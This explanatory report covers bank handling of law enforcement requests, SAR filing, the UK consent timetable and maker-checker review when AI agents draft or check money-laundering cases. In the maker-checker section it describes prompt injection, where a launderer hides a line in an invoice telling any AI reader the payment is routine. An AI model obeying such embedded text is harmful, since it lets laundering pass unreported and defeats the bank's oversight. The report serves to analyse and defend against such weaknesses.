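British police get similar powers from the Proceeds of Crime Act. A judge can make a production order for records about a person under investigation, though the bank doesn't have to hand over legally privileged material. An account monitoring order lets investigators follow money as it moves through an account. To get an account freezing order, they need to persuade a magistrates' court that there are reasonable grounds to suspect the money came from crime or is meant for it.

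### The search that software mostly does

Section 314(a) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act set up the system agencies use to ask banks about named suspects. FinCEN posts new names on a secure website every two weeks. Each bank looks for accounts the suspects held in the past 12 months and transactions they made without an account in the past six months. It ticks a box beside each match and sends no other details, and a bank with no matches doesn't reply. A match is only a lead, so the agency still needs a subpoena or similar authority to obtain documents.

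FinCEN's December 2025 *Supporting Statement*, which justifies the paperwork, estimates an average of four minutes per name, down from 32 minutes in its 2022 estimate. FinCEN lowered the figure partly because it understands that most institutions have well-established and often automated searches. Smaller institutions described more work. A small credit union said its software was costly and still left some manual review, and another commenter said staff at its credit union may need one or two days for a request.

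The total may also be too low. FinCEN assumes about 580 names a year, which would take each institution about 39 hours at four minutes per name. But its review of fiscal 2025 counted 6,883 subjects, which would take about 459 hours at the same rate. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but the difference matters to a small bank deciding whether to buy software.

Most of the organisations that commented wanted agencies to supply more identifying details, because a common name like Mehmet Yilmaz produces false matches. A person may have to resolve ambiguous names even when the rest of the search is automatic.

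A match should also have a limited effect on the customer. According to FFIEC's *Information Sharing*, people on these lists need only be reasonably suspected, and nobody updates a list when an investigation is dropped or a suspect is cleared. FinCEN advises against filing a SAR only because a customer is on the list, and strongly discourages closing an account for that reason alone. An agent that permanently raised a customer's risk score after a match would be treating a one-time inquiry as a watchlist. Banks may let a vendor run the search if the vendor keeps the names confidential, but they generally can't share the lists with their own foreign offices.

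### Why a request does not by itself require a SAR

A bank does not have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) just because it receives a national security letter from the FBI about a customer. In *Interpretive Letter #1003* (2004), the OCC told a bank that had asked about this that the duty to report comes from suspicious activity in the account, and that a national security letter is not such activity. As with a subpoena, the bank should leave the national security letter out of any SAR it does file.

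The OCC answered only for national security letters and the banks it supervised, and it promised to raise the question with the other regulators. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of the examiners' manual, now applies the principle to any law enforcement inquiry.

A bank that receives a subpoena about a customer, such as a caterer, still has to review her account. An investigator should go through her deposits, payments and past alerts and ask whether the bank can explain them. Prosecutors may have wanted her records only because she catered a suspect's wedding. If the account shows just one ordinary payment from him, the bank would have nothing to report. But if the review found a series of cash deposits just below $10,000, the bank might file a suspicious activity report (SAR) about them.

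A bank that filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) after every subpoena would mostly be telling law enforcement about people already under investigation. An AI agent can do most of the review, but it needs to know that a subpoena exists without mentioning it in the draft SAR. The bank investigator who approves the draft should check that it doesn't mention the subpoena. Banks can't rely on examiners to catch mistakes with national security letters, because examiners don't read individual letters and check only whether the bank has procedures for reviewing the customers concerned.

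### The keep-open request in detail

Suppose the caterer's bank is about to close her account, but federal investigators interested in the oven seller want it kept open while they follow her payments. Under FinCEN's *Requests by Law Enforcement for Financial Institutions to Maintain Accounts* (2007), they should make the request in writing. A supervisory agent or a Justice Department lawyer should issue it for a federal agency, and a supervisor or prosecutor should issue it for a state or local one. The request should cover no more than six months, but the agency can ask again after that.

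FinCEN also recommends keeping the letter for at least five years after it expires. If the bank knows about an investigation, for example from a subpoena, FinCEN recommends that the bank speak to law enforcement before deciding what to do with the account.

Congress added a safe harbor to the U.S. Code in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. A bank that keeps an account open as a law enforcement agency asked is not liable for doing so under the Bank Secrecy Act, and supervisors can't take action against it under that Act solely for keeping the account open.

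The protection has several conditions. A federal agency must notify FinCEN before it sends the request, while a state, tribal or local agency needs FinCEN's agreement. The request must include an end date. Within two business days of sending it, the agency must give FinCEN a copy and say whether the bank has complied. Because these steps are the agency's job, the bank can't tell from the letter alone whether they have happened, so an employee should ask.

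The safe harbor doesn't cover anything the bank did before the date of the request or after the request ends. If the bank had suspected the caterer for a year before the letter arrived, the letter wouldn't excuse what the bank did during that year. The protection also applies only to the Bank Secrecy Act, not to sanctions law. If the oven seller turned out to be a blocked company, the bank could not pay it just because investigators wanted to see where the money went.

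The bank can still refuse a request to keep an account open. According to regulators' joint answers, republished by the credit union regulator NCUA (2021), it should not face criticism solely for agreeing to keep an account open or for closing it. A bank might reasonably close the account if other customers were losing money to a fraud that ran through it. Refusing would be harder to justify if keeping the account open only meant handling a few more alerts, since closing it could end the investigation.

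If the bank agrees, it must keep monitoring the caterer and filing SARs, including reports on continuing activity. An agent can continue that work. But after the fourth SAR it may well recommend a customer exit, and if only two managers know about the letter, a colleague who doesn't know could approve the recommendation. The bank needs a way to stop the closure without telling everyone on the case why. An instruction to refer any exit to one named manager would probably be enough.

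### The British consent timetable

A British bank that pays out money it suspects is criminal risks committing a money laundering offence itself. It can protect itself by asking the National Crime Agency for consent, which the agency calls a defence against money laundering. Suppose the caterer banks in Birmingham and tries to send her supplier £20,000 on Tuesday 1 December 2026. The Proceeds of Crime Act sets the timetable:

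1. The nominated officer reports his suspicion that day and asks for consent to make the payment. The bank holds the money.
2. The agency has seven working days, starting on 2 December, so its time runs out at the end of Thursday 10 December. If it agrees or doesn't answer by then, the bank may pay.
3. If the agency refuses on 10 December, a 31-day period begins that day and ends on 9 January 2027. The bank can't pay during this time. Investigators can use it to apply for an account freezing order.
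4. If they haven't obtained an order or an extension by then, the bank may pay from 10 January.
5. Investigators can ask a court for extensions of up to 31 days each and 186 days in all. The hold could therefore last until 14 July.

An agent can count the days more reliably than a busy clerk. It could also release the payment automatically on 11 December, but that would be unwise if the bank had learned something new in the meantime. Consent protects the bank from prosecution for the payment it described to the agency. It doesn't show that the money is clean, and the lack of a reply is even weaker evidence of that.

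The caterer will want to know where her money is. Bank staff commit the offence of tipping off if they reveal that the bank has filed a report and this is likely to harm an investigation. They can tell her that the payment is delayed and that the bank can't yet give a date, but they shouldn't mention the report, the request for consent or the National Crime Agency. HSBC was similarly brief with Jayesh Shah, and it won the case he brought.

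Staff shouldn't invent a computer fault, because the customer may discover that it's untrue. FinCEN's September 2026 statement gives US banks somewhat more freedom by letting them discuss the transactions themselves.

A chatbot could reveal that a customer has been reported without mentioning the report. If it tells most customers why a payment is late but tells reported customers that it can't discuss the matter, people will soon learn what the second answer means. The bank could avoid this by using the same wording for several kinds of delay and passing persistent callers to trained staff.

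### What an agent can prepare and what people decide

An AI agent can log a request, work out the deadline, find the accounts, assemble the records and check that no month of statements is missing. These tasks take up much of the time spent on a request. Banks have stronger reasons to keep people for the remaining decisions than for these tasks.

Someone has to verify that the request is real. US banks must give the police the documents behind a SAR without a subpoena, so an impostor with a convincing email could obtain a great deal of information. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Supporting Documentation* (2007) tells banks to have procedures for verifying the requester's identity, such as contacting the person's field office independently or inspecting credentials face to face. An AI agent could look up the office's number and perhaps make the call, but it can't inspect credentials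 in person.

The bank must decide what a law enforcement request covers. The documents behind a suspicious activity report (SAR) include everything that helped the bank decide to file, even if the report doesn't mention it. If an investigator relied on an AI agent's summary, the summary probably counts, and the agent's log might too. The bank must keep these documents for five years. At the bank described in the OCC's 2019 letter, a request for the data behind an automated report would also prompt a manual investigation.

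Lawyers have to look for privileged material before the bank hands over records. An AI agent told to collect everything about a customer might include an email in which the bank's lawyer discussed whether to close her account. Software can flag emails with lawyers' names on them, but a lawyer should decide the difficult cases, because the bank may be unable to undo a disclosure.

Urgent calls leave bank employees less time to check a request. US law allows an agency to obtain records without the usual steps if delay would create an imminent danger of injury, serious property damage or a suspect's escape. The agency must give the bank a signed certificate and file a sworn statement in court within five days of getting the records. An employee who takes such a call must act quickly if someone has been kidnapped, but an impostor would also claim that the matter was urgent.

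Trust is a weaker reason for people to handle these requests, since no rule requires it. Still, a prosecutor who knows the bank's compliance officer may be more willing to explain what she needs and accept fewer records.

No bank discussed so far has announced an agent that answers subpoenas or keep-open requests without a person. The agents at Starling and Amalgamated investigate alerts, and the section 314(a) search is the closest to an automatic reply. Banks may have automated more than they have disclosed, because they have little reason to advertise how they respond to law enforcement. But automating this work would probably save them less than automating alert investigations, since most banks likely receive far fewer requests than alerts.

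### When FinCEN's systems went offline

On 24 November 2026, FinCEN disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to some of its systems and that it had taken several offline. Companies that file reports for banks had seen automated batch submissions fail since 18 November, according to Network Security Magazine's *U.S. Treasury’s FinCEN Takes Some Systems Offline After Cyber Intrusion* (2026), but FinCEN hadn't confirmed that the intrusion was the cause. The filing website stayed up, though some services may have been unavailable.

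IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026) reports that FinCEN gave banks that used the batch channel until 30 December to file reports due between 18 November and 29 December. They still had to monitor transactions as usual. CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* says FinCEN kept its telephone hotline open for banks that needed to get information to law enforcement quickly.

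A SAR on the caterer due on 20 November could therefore have arrived 40 days later without breaking the deadline. That would do little harm if her deposits had stopped. But if she was about to empty her account and send the money to Turkey, an employee would have had to recognise the urgency and phone the hotline. An agent could have given that employee the facts within seconds. Staff also had a new reason to check who was contacting them, because Network Security Magazine warned of fraudulent emails disguised as FinCEN filing notices.

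## How does the two-person rule work when one of the two is an AI agent?

When a bank reports a customer, one employee usually prepares the work and another approves it. Bankers call this maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. In the caterer's case, the investigator is the maker and the committee that decides whether to file is the checker. FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program* tells US examiners to look for this kind of separation "to the extent possible". For example, it says employees who complete SARs generally shouldn't also decide whether to file them. FFIEC accepts that at a small bank one employee may do several of these jobs.

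The FFIEC wrote this rule about employees. If an agent completes the form and a person decides, the bank has formally separated the two jobs, but the separation may protect the bank much less than it did with two employees.

### What the checker is there to stop

The most common problem is error. An investigator can overlook an account that a colleague may notice. Fraud is rarer, but an investigator could take a bribe from a launderer to close an alert. Under maker-checker, he would need an accomplice to do so.

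The rule also protects staff from pressure. A manager who earns a bonus on the caterer's business may insist that her deposits are harmless. In *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?*, Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda (2021) considered a similar dispute, in which the business unit knows the customer and sees no need for a report. They say the bank's Bank Secrecy Act officer decides and must be able to act with authority and independence.

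Maker-checker needs four conditions to work:

- The maker and the checker are separate people.
- They have separate incentives, so the checker gains nothing by approving.
- The checker can see the evidence as well as the maker's account of it.
- The checker can refuse, and a refusal stops the decision.

### An agent prepares the case and a person checks it

Amalgamated Bank uses this arrangement. The incentives seem better than with two colleagues, because the caterer can't bribe an agent and the agent earns nothing by closing her alert. But if the manager who approves closures also wrote the agent's instruction to treat payments to equipment suppliers as legitimate, he is checking his own judgment, even though the log shows two parties.

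Access to the evidence is the condition that weakens most. Much of the time saved comes from the reviewer not gathering the records herself, so she may see only the agent's summary. Suppose an agent wrongly clears 100 cases. In 25, its summary includes the right evidence but draws the wrong conclusion. In the other 75, it leaves out the record that mattered, such as one showing that six other customers pay the caterer's Turkish supplier. A careful reviewer might catch 20 of the 25, but nothing in the summaries would alert her to the 75, so she would miss 80 of the 100 mistakes.

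### A person prepares the case and an agent checks it

In this arrangement, the agent does quality control. Ankura, a consultancy with its own product for this work, describes the job in *The Cinderella Effect* as checking dispositions, investigations and SAR filings against the bank's procedures before they go out. People usually have time to check only a sample, but an agent could read every file.

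Having an AI agent review an investigator's work protects fairly well against fraud, since an investigator who closes a friend's alert can't persuade the agent to ignore it. He could still learn what the agent checks for and write a file that passes. The agent also sees only what he recorded, and he can follow every procedure and still reach the wrong conclusion.

The power to refuse weakens most. If the agent objects that nobody asked the caterer for an invoice, somebody has to decide whether the objection matters. If that person is the investigator who closed the alert, the agent has only given advice. The bank can largely fix this by sending objections to someone else and keeping the alert open until that person answers.

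An agent's objection can also help staff resist pressure. A manager who wants the caterer left alone can pressure a junior colleague without leaving a record, but the log will record that the agent recommended a SAR and who overruled it.

### One agent checks another and a person samples

McKinsey recommends having people check samples and putting a quality-assurance agent in every group of agents. In most cases, the maker and the checker are then both agents.

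Separation is weakest when both the maker and the checker are AI agents. The two may run on the same model, read the same file and follow instructions from the same team. If that team is judged on how many alerts it clears, it also has an incentive to adjust the checker until it stops raising objections.

Some of McKinsey's checking agents can correct a problem and run the task again. McKinsey suggests this for minor faults such as a badly formatted input, where it is harmless, but it would be risky for a disputed conclusion. According to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, a later McKinsey report found that in the least consistent of the published evaluations, about one run in four gave a different answer to the same input. If the checker rejects a closure and the maker tries again, a bad closure may pass on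 the second or third attempt, so a person should see the rejected version.

Using AI agents as reviewers makes fraud easier in one respect. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, the April 2026 paper on a system that recommends whether to escalate alerts, warns of prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions that a language model may follow. A launderer could hide a line in an invoice telling any AI reader that the payment is routine. If both reviewers were AI agents, the same line might fool both, whereas he would have to bribe two employees separately.

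### How shared mistakes undo the second check

Suppose 1,000 cases warrant a SAR, and the maker and the checker each miss 10% of them when tested alone. The number of cases both miss depends on whether they tend to miss the same ones.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the maker misses | 100 | 100 |
| Of those, cases the checker also misses | 10 | 80 |
| Share of all 1,000 cases that pass both | 1% | 8% |
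| Cases only the checker would miss | 90 | 20 |
| Checker's miss rate when tested alone | 10% | 10% |

The second check catches nine-tenths of the maker's misses if the maker and checker make independent mistakes, but only a fifth if they share mistakes. A vendor could truthfully advertise either checker as 90% accurate, so the bank has to test the maker and the checker on the same cases and count how many both missed to tell them apart.

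Measurements of current models suggest that the second column is pessimistic but plausible. For *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted labels. On one test set, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The shared mistakes in the table correspond to a correlation of 0.78. At 0.56, about 60 of the 1,000 cases would pass both agents.

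Buying the checker from a different company may not help much. In the same tests, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Changing the prompt style also made no clear difference among the smaller models on that test set.

Errors overlapped much less, with a correlation of 0.07, when Hossain and colleagues paired a leading model with a smaller open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. But the smaller models were right only about 66% of the time. The averages allow a rough estimate of what a bank would gain from such a pair if the maker were right 92% of the time:

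| Checker | Both wrong | The two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model, 92% accurate | 4.8% of cases | 6% of cases |
| A smaller open-weight model, 66% accurate | 3.6% of cases | 35% of cases |

The less accurate checker would let fewer mistakes through, but people would have to settle more than five times as many disagreements.

Choosing between two chatbot responses is a different task from investigating the caterer, so these figures may not carry over to alerts, but the general pattern appears elsewhere. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models,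 even from different developers. Models also overrated weaker models they graded, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same one.

Even a different type of software may not provide an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one of the decision models made with high confidence, even at higher effort settings.

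Two human investigators aren't fully independent either, because they attend the same training and follow the same procedures. At Emigrant Bank, staff dismissed a correct sanctions alert because the bank's guidance was wrong. The 1% figure therefore makes human pairs look more reliable than they are, too. None of these studies measured how often two bank employees miss the same case, so they can't show that a pair of agents is worse than a pair of humans.

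### How many checking agents does a bank need?

According to The Tribune, McKinsey estimates that 30% to 50% of an agent network may need to be dedicated to quality assurance and traceability. Traceability means recording where each claim came from so that someone else can check it. If that share refers to the number of agents, a network of 20 would have six to ten doing this work. The estimate doesn't measure how many mistakes they would catch.

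Extra checkers add little if they make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0.56, six judges are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to about 1.7. Adding more judges would never bring the equivalent number to 1.8.

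The formula applies only when all the checkers answer the same question. Ten agents could be much more useful than six if one compares dates, another adds up deposits and another searches for accounts the maker left out. McKinsey's percentage is therefore a poor guide to the quality of checking unless the bank also knows what each agent checks.

Banks will be tempted to use more agents because people are expensive. McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running an agent on a banking customer service task, and the AI model 20% to 25%. One way it lists to cut oversight costs is to check samples instead of every output, but it warns that in regulated work this is a decision about risk as well as efficiency.

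### The validation agent in Co-Investigator AI

Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, describe a system that drafts SAR narratives and has a checking agent built in. It works in five steps:

1. Software turns the alert and the customer's records into structured summaries.
2. An agent identifies the likely types of crime, and a planning agent starts specialist agents for matters such as country risk or unusually rapid payments.
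3. A writing agent combines their findings into a draft.
4. A validation agent checks the draft as soon as it is finished.
5. An investigator sees the problems it flagged and edits the draft.

The validation agent compares the amounts, dates and identities in the draft with the customer data from the first step. This check is fairly independent because the writing agent didn't produce that data. If the draft gives the caterer's wire as $62,000 instead of $26,000, the amount won't match the data.

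The validation agent also compares the draft with the specialist agents' findings and with narratives that investigators approved in the past, but these checks are much less independent. If the country-risk agent overlooked something about the Turkish supplier, the draft will omit it too, and the validation agent will find that the draft matches the findings. Similarly, comparing the draft with past narratives can lead the agent to treat investigators' old habits as the standard.

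Before putting the system into use, Naik and colleagues tested it more independently, using a separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to help compare the system's drafts with narratives that investigators had written. A live case has no investigator-written narrative to compare with.

Six investigators at a financial technology company then rated the drafts an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency, which the paper converts to 70% and 61%. The efficiency score reflects the investigators' opinions of the drafts' usefulness, and the paper doesn't report timing the work, yet its conclusion describes the score as a time saving of around 61%. The paper also doesn't report how many errors the validation agent caught or missed, so the agent's value as a checker is unknown.

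### Recording a view before seeing the agent's

A bank can make a reviewer more independent by hiding the agent's recommendation at first. The investigator reads the alert and the caterer's records, then writes down a disposition and her main reason before seeing the agent's conclusion. If she wrote "escalate, no invoice" and the agent recommends closing the alert as seasonal trade, she has to explain any change of mind.

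The argument for this design is mostly common sense. Neither Co-Investigator AI nor the triage paper tested it, and in Co-Investigator AI the investigator starts from a finished draft. The design also takes more of the investigator's time, because she repeats some of the agent's work, and it doesn't help if the agent chose which records she sees.

A bank could limit the cost by using the design only where agents are weakest. The Vietnamese news site CafeF reports in *McKinsey* that agents did better on tasks they could verify against data than on judgments, such as whether a customer's behaviour makes sense or whether a negative news story is about the right person. The main question about the caterer is whether its behaviour makes sense.

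### Linking claims to records and testing the reasons

The triage paper has the most detailed results on checking an agent's reasoning. Its language model receives a set of labelled records, lists the evidence for and against its recommendation, and must cite the records in every paragraph. An automatic verifier then checks that each cited record exists and that the draft's amounts and dates match the records, and sends faulty drafts back for correction. These checks don't require a language model, so they need not share the model's mistakes.

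A further stage uses counterfactual checks to test whether the stated reasons drive the recommendation. The system changes one important fact, for example by removing a payment to a risky company, and uses a set of rules or a scoring model to confirm that the change should matter. It then runs the language model again to see whether the explanation changes accordingly. It also deletes records that the explanation cited. If an agent closed the caterer's alert because of an invoice, deleting the invoice should change its reasoning.

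| | Model alone | With records to cite | With counterfactual checks too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited record supports | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Rate of wrong amounts or dates | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Rate of invented policy | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Explanations that adjust when a record is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Escalations that were correct | 31% | 49% | 53% |
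| Suspicious alerts escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model records to cite. The counterfactual checks mainly made the explanations more faithful to the evidence, though about a quarter still did not change when their evidence was removed. The system missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts. Links help a reviewer confirm what the agent wrote, but the verifier and the model work from the same bundle, so neither can detect a record missing from it.

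The researchers used synthetic alerts and no human reviewers, so their results don't show whether an investigator makes better decisions with this material. They also didn't test the list of contradicting evidence separately from the other features.

A bank can instead have another agent look for counter-evidence. Commerzbank (2026) describes "sceptics", agents trained to challenge the work of others, in a project to move old software into a new programming language. People then test the resulting code. This testing is harder to copy in financial crime, because a test can show that a program fails, whereas a wrongly closed alert looks the same as a correctly closed one.

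### Starting again from the alert

The most direct way to find what an agent left out is to pick closed alerts at random and have an investigator redo them from the beginning, without the agent's file. She searches the records herself, so she can find the six other customers even if the agent never mentioned them. Neither Co-Investigator AI nor the triage paper reports a trial of this, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what it would take.

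The agent at the invented bank closes 90,000 alerts and gets one in 200 wrong. If investigators redid 300 of these closures and recognised every error they met, they would still have a 22% chance of finding none, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the agent was working well. They would need to redo about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At 45 minutes each, that would take 450 hours, or about a quarter of one employee's working year.

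## Does human review weaken under automation and throughput targets?

A reviewer who has the evidence and the power to refuse an agent's recommendation may still approve a bad one. She may trust the agent too much, stop expecting mistakes, lose the skill to spot them, or lack the time to disagree. Researchers have studied these problems mostly outside banking. The evidence from banks comes largely from enforcement cases and concerns how staff shortages determined which alerts anyone looked at.

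### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence in front of her, or she may miss something because the software didn't flag it. Suppose an agent closes the caterer's alert as wedding-season trade, but the dates on the screen show that the caterer made the deposits in February. A reviewer who approves the closure makes the first mistake. She makes the second if the agent leaves out the six other customers who pay the Turkish supplier and she doesn't search for them.

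Doctors can follow wrong AI advice even after training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered scores on them by about 28 points on average.

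Experience seems to protect reviewers only partly against wrong automated suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

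Both experiments are small, and the researchers planted far more errors than a bank would tolerate in a working agent. But the written case or image contained what the doctors needed to reject the advice, an advantage many bank reviewers lack.

### When mistakes are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears. In a laboratory study, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

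The agent at the invented bank gets one closure in 200 wrong. A reviewer who checks 28 of its closures a day will see a mistake about once every seven working days. If she approves everything without reading it, she will still be right 99.5% of the time, so her own results give her little reason to slow down. She also gets almost no practice at recognising bad closures, and nobody tells her about the bad ones she approves.

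A more accurate agent can therefore lead reviewers to miss a larger share of its mistakes, even as fewer mistakes get through overall. At the laboratory rates, an agent that was wrong in half of 10,000 cases would make 5,000 mistakes, of which reviewers would miss 350. An agent that was wrong in 1% of the 10,000 would make 100 mistakes, of which they would miss 30. Almost all of the drop from 350 to 30 comes from the agent's accuracy, so a bank would be mistaken to attribute it to its reviewers.

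Looking for a tool in a picture is quicker and simpler than judging a year of payments, so the 30% figure can't be applied to banks, though the effect there probably runs in the same direction.

### Losing the skill to investigate

Colonoscopy provides the clearest recent evidence that professionals get worse at work they share with software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres began using it to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22% in the three months after.

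The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of the drop. If the AI did cause the drop, it happened quickly, even though each doctor had done thousands of these examinations.

Investigation teams could lose skills in a similar way. A junior reviewer who has gone through 500 caterers' accounts knows roughly what a caterer's transactions look like in a normal June. She learned this while gathering records, the work banks most want to automate. If AI agents take over first-level review, today's investigators may keep their judgment for a while, but their successors will not have had the same practice.

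Banks already struggled to review automated alerts before they had AI agents. American Banker's *How staffing inadequacies are driving AML troubles* quotes a specialist named Rosenbaum, who describes banks that have enough staff, but staff who don't fully understand their monitoring tools. An investigator who doesn't know why the software produced an alert can't easily tell whether the explanation in the file resolves it.

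One partial remedy is for people to keep investigating cases themselves. An investigator who redoes randomly selected closures from the original alert would get practice while also testing the agent.

### What it costs to disagree

Approving a recommendation usually takes one click, but to reject it, the reviewer may have to write her reasons, find records that the agent didn't collect and persuade a supervisor. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested a mild version of this imbalance in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Some only had to flag wrong suggestions, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections put less effort into the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

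A throughput target makes the extra time needed to disagree with the agent a bigger problem for the reviewer. Suppose she has 420 working minutes to finish 60 cases, and agreeing takes 6 minutes while disagreeing takes 30. If she disagrees twice, she finishes with 12 minutes to spare. If the agent makes three mistakes and she catches them all, she needs 432 minutes and misses her target. Her manager will see the missed target that evening, but may never find out about a mistake she lets through.

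The bank can change this without spending much. It could count a rejected recommendation as several cases toward the reviewer's target, or let the reviewer send a doubtful file to a colleague with a one-sentence explanation. Either would bring the effort of disagreeing closer to that of agreeing.

### Child-welfare screeners who resisted wrong scores

Human reviewers don't always follow automated scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of possible child abuse. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they could not see the error and even where overriding the score required a supervisor's approval.

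This evidence comes from professionals doing their real jobs over a long period, so it deserves at least as much weight as an experiment with invented cases. The findings may conflict because the screeners, unlike the doctors, had formed a view that didn't depend on the score. They had spoken to the caller and could look through the family's records themselves. Many had also done the job before the county introduced the score.

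A bank investigator who opens the caterer's account history herself resembles the screeners. If an agent instead gives her a finished summary that begins with a recommendation, she has less information of her own to check it against than the doctors did. An agent's written argument may also be harder to resist than a bare number because it gives reasons, though the Allegheny study can't show this.

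In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued from the earlier research that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. In his view, the policies do harm because the promise of a human check makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts blame to whoever approved its output. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

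Allegheny shows that some people do catch errors, so Green's argument doesn't apply everywhere. But his proposal still holds. The doctors and the screeners performed so differently that a bank can't assume its own staff will behave like either group, and none of the banks discussed so far has published how often its investigators catch an agent's mistakes.

### A 420-minute day

The effect of a throughput target is easiest to see in the time each case takes. KPMG's interviewees said preparing a case took 45 minutes before automation. Suppose an investigator then needs 15 minutes to judge the case, and works 420 minutes a day excluding breaks and meetings.

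| | Gathering | Judgment | Cases a day | Investigators needed for 10,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 7 | 6.5 |
| An agent gathers the records | None | 15 minutes | 28 | 1.6 |
| An agent gathers the records, and the target is 60 | None | 7 minutes | 60 | 0.8 |

The last column assumes 220 working days a year. Automating the gathering saves almost five investigators and leaves the time for judgment unchanged. Raising the target from 28 to 60 saves less than one more investigator but cuts the time for judgment by more than half, which accounts for nearly all of the damage to review.

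The figure of 28 cases may already be too high, because it is based on investigators doing no thinking while they gather records. Suppose an investigator spends 10 of those 45 minutes working something out, such as why six unrelated customers pay the same supplier. To keep all her thinking time, she would need 25 minutes per case and would finish about 17 cases.

It also assumes the agent saves all the gathering time. FNBO says its agents halve research time. At that rate, gathering would still take 22.5 minutes, and the investigator could finish 11 cases a day. If her manager had set a target of 14 based on a vendor's projection, she would have 7.5 minutes per case left for judgment, half of what she had before the bank bought the agent.

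A growing backlog puts the same pressure on staff as an announced target. Daddio, another specialist quoted in American Banker's article, says banks often bring in contractors to clear the backlog after an enforcement order, then let them go once things return to normal, which leaves the original staff shortage in place.

### Banks that fitted their alerts to their staff

U.S. Bank dealt with a shortage of investigators by producing fewer alerts. In February 2018, FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) imposed a $185 million penalty on the bank for violating the Bank Secrecy Act, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) gives the same date and amount. FinCEN's announcement said the bank had capped alerts instead of paying to investigate suspicious activity.

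BankersOnline's *OCC penalizes former U.S. Bank officer* summarises the OCC's finding that U.S. Bank used what the regulator called alert suppression techniques to hold alerts at an "artificial level" that its staff could handle. Some suspicious activity went uninvestigated as a result, and the practice continued until at least 2014. According to the OCC, Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, neither corrected the problem nor raised it with his superiors. FinCEN fined him $450,000.

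At TD Bank, a limit on spending had a similar effect. According to an article on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, the US Justice Department found that the bank had postponed or cancelled anti-money-laundering projects to keep to a "flat cost paradigm". Its monitoring hardly changed from 2014 to 2022. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went through without automated monitoring. JD Supra's *TD Bank gets $1.3 Billion Penalty from FinCEN* adds that the bank consistently chose the cheapest way to deal with problems.

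FinCEN found that TD had willfully failed to file SARs on thousands of transactions totalling about $1.5 billion. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank admitted only the facts it had already admitted in its plea agreements with the Justice Department.

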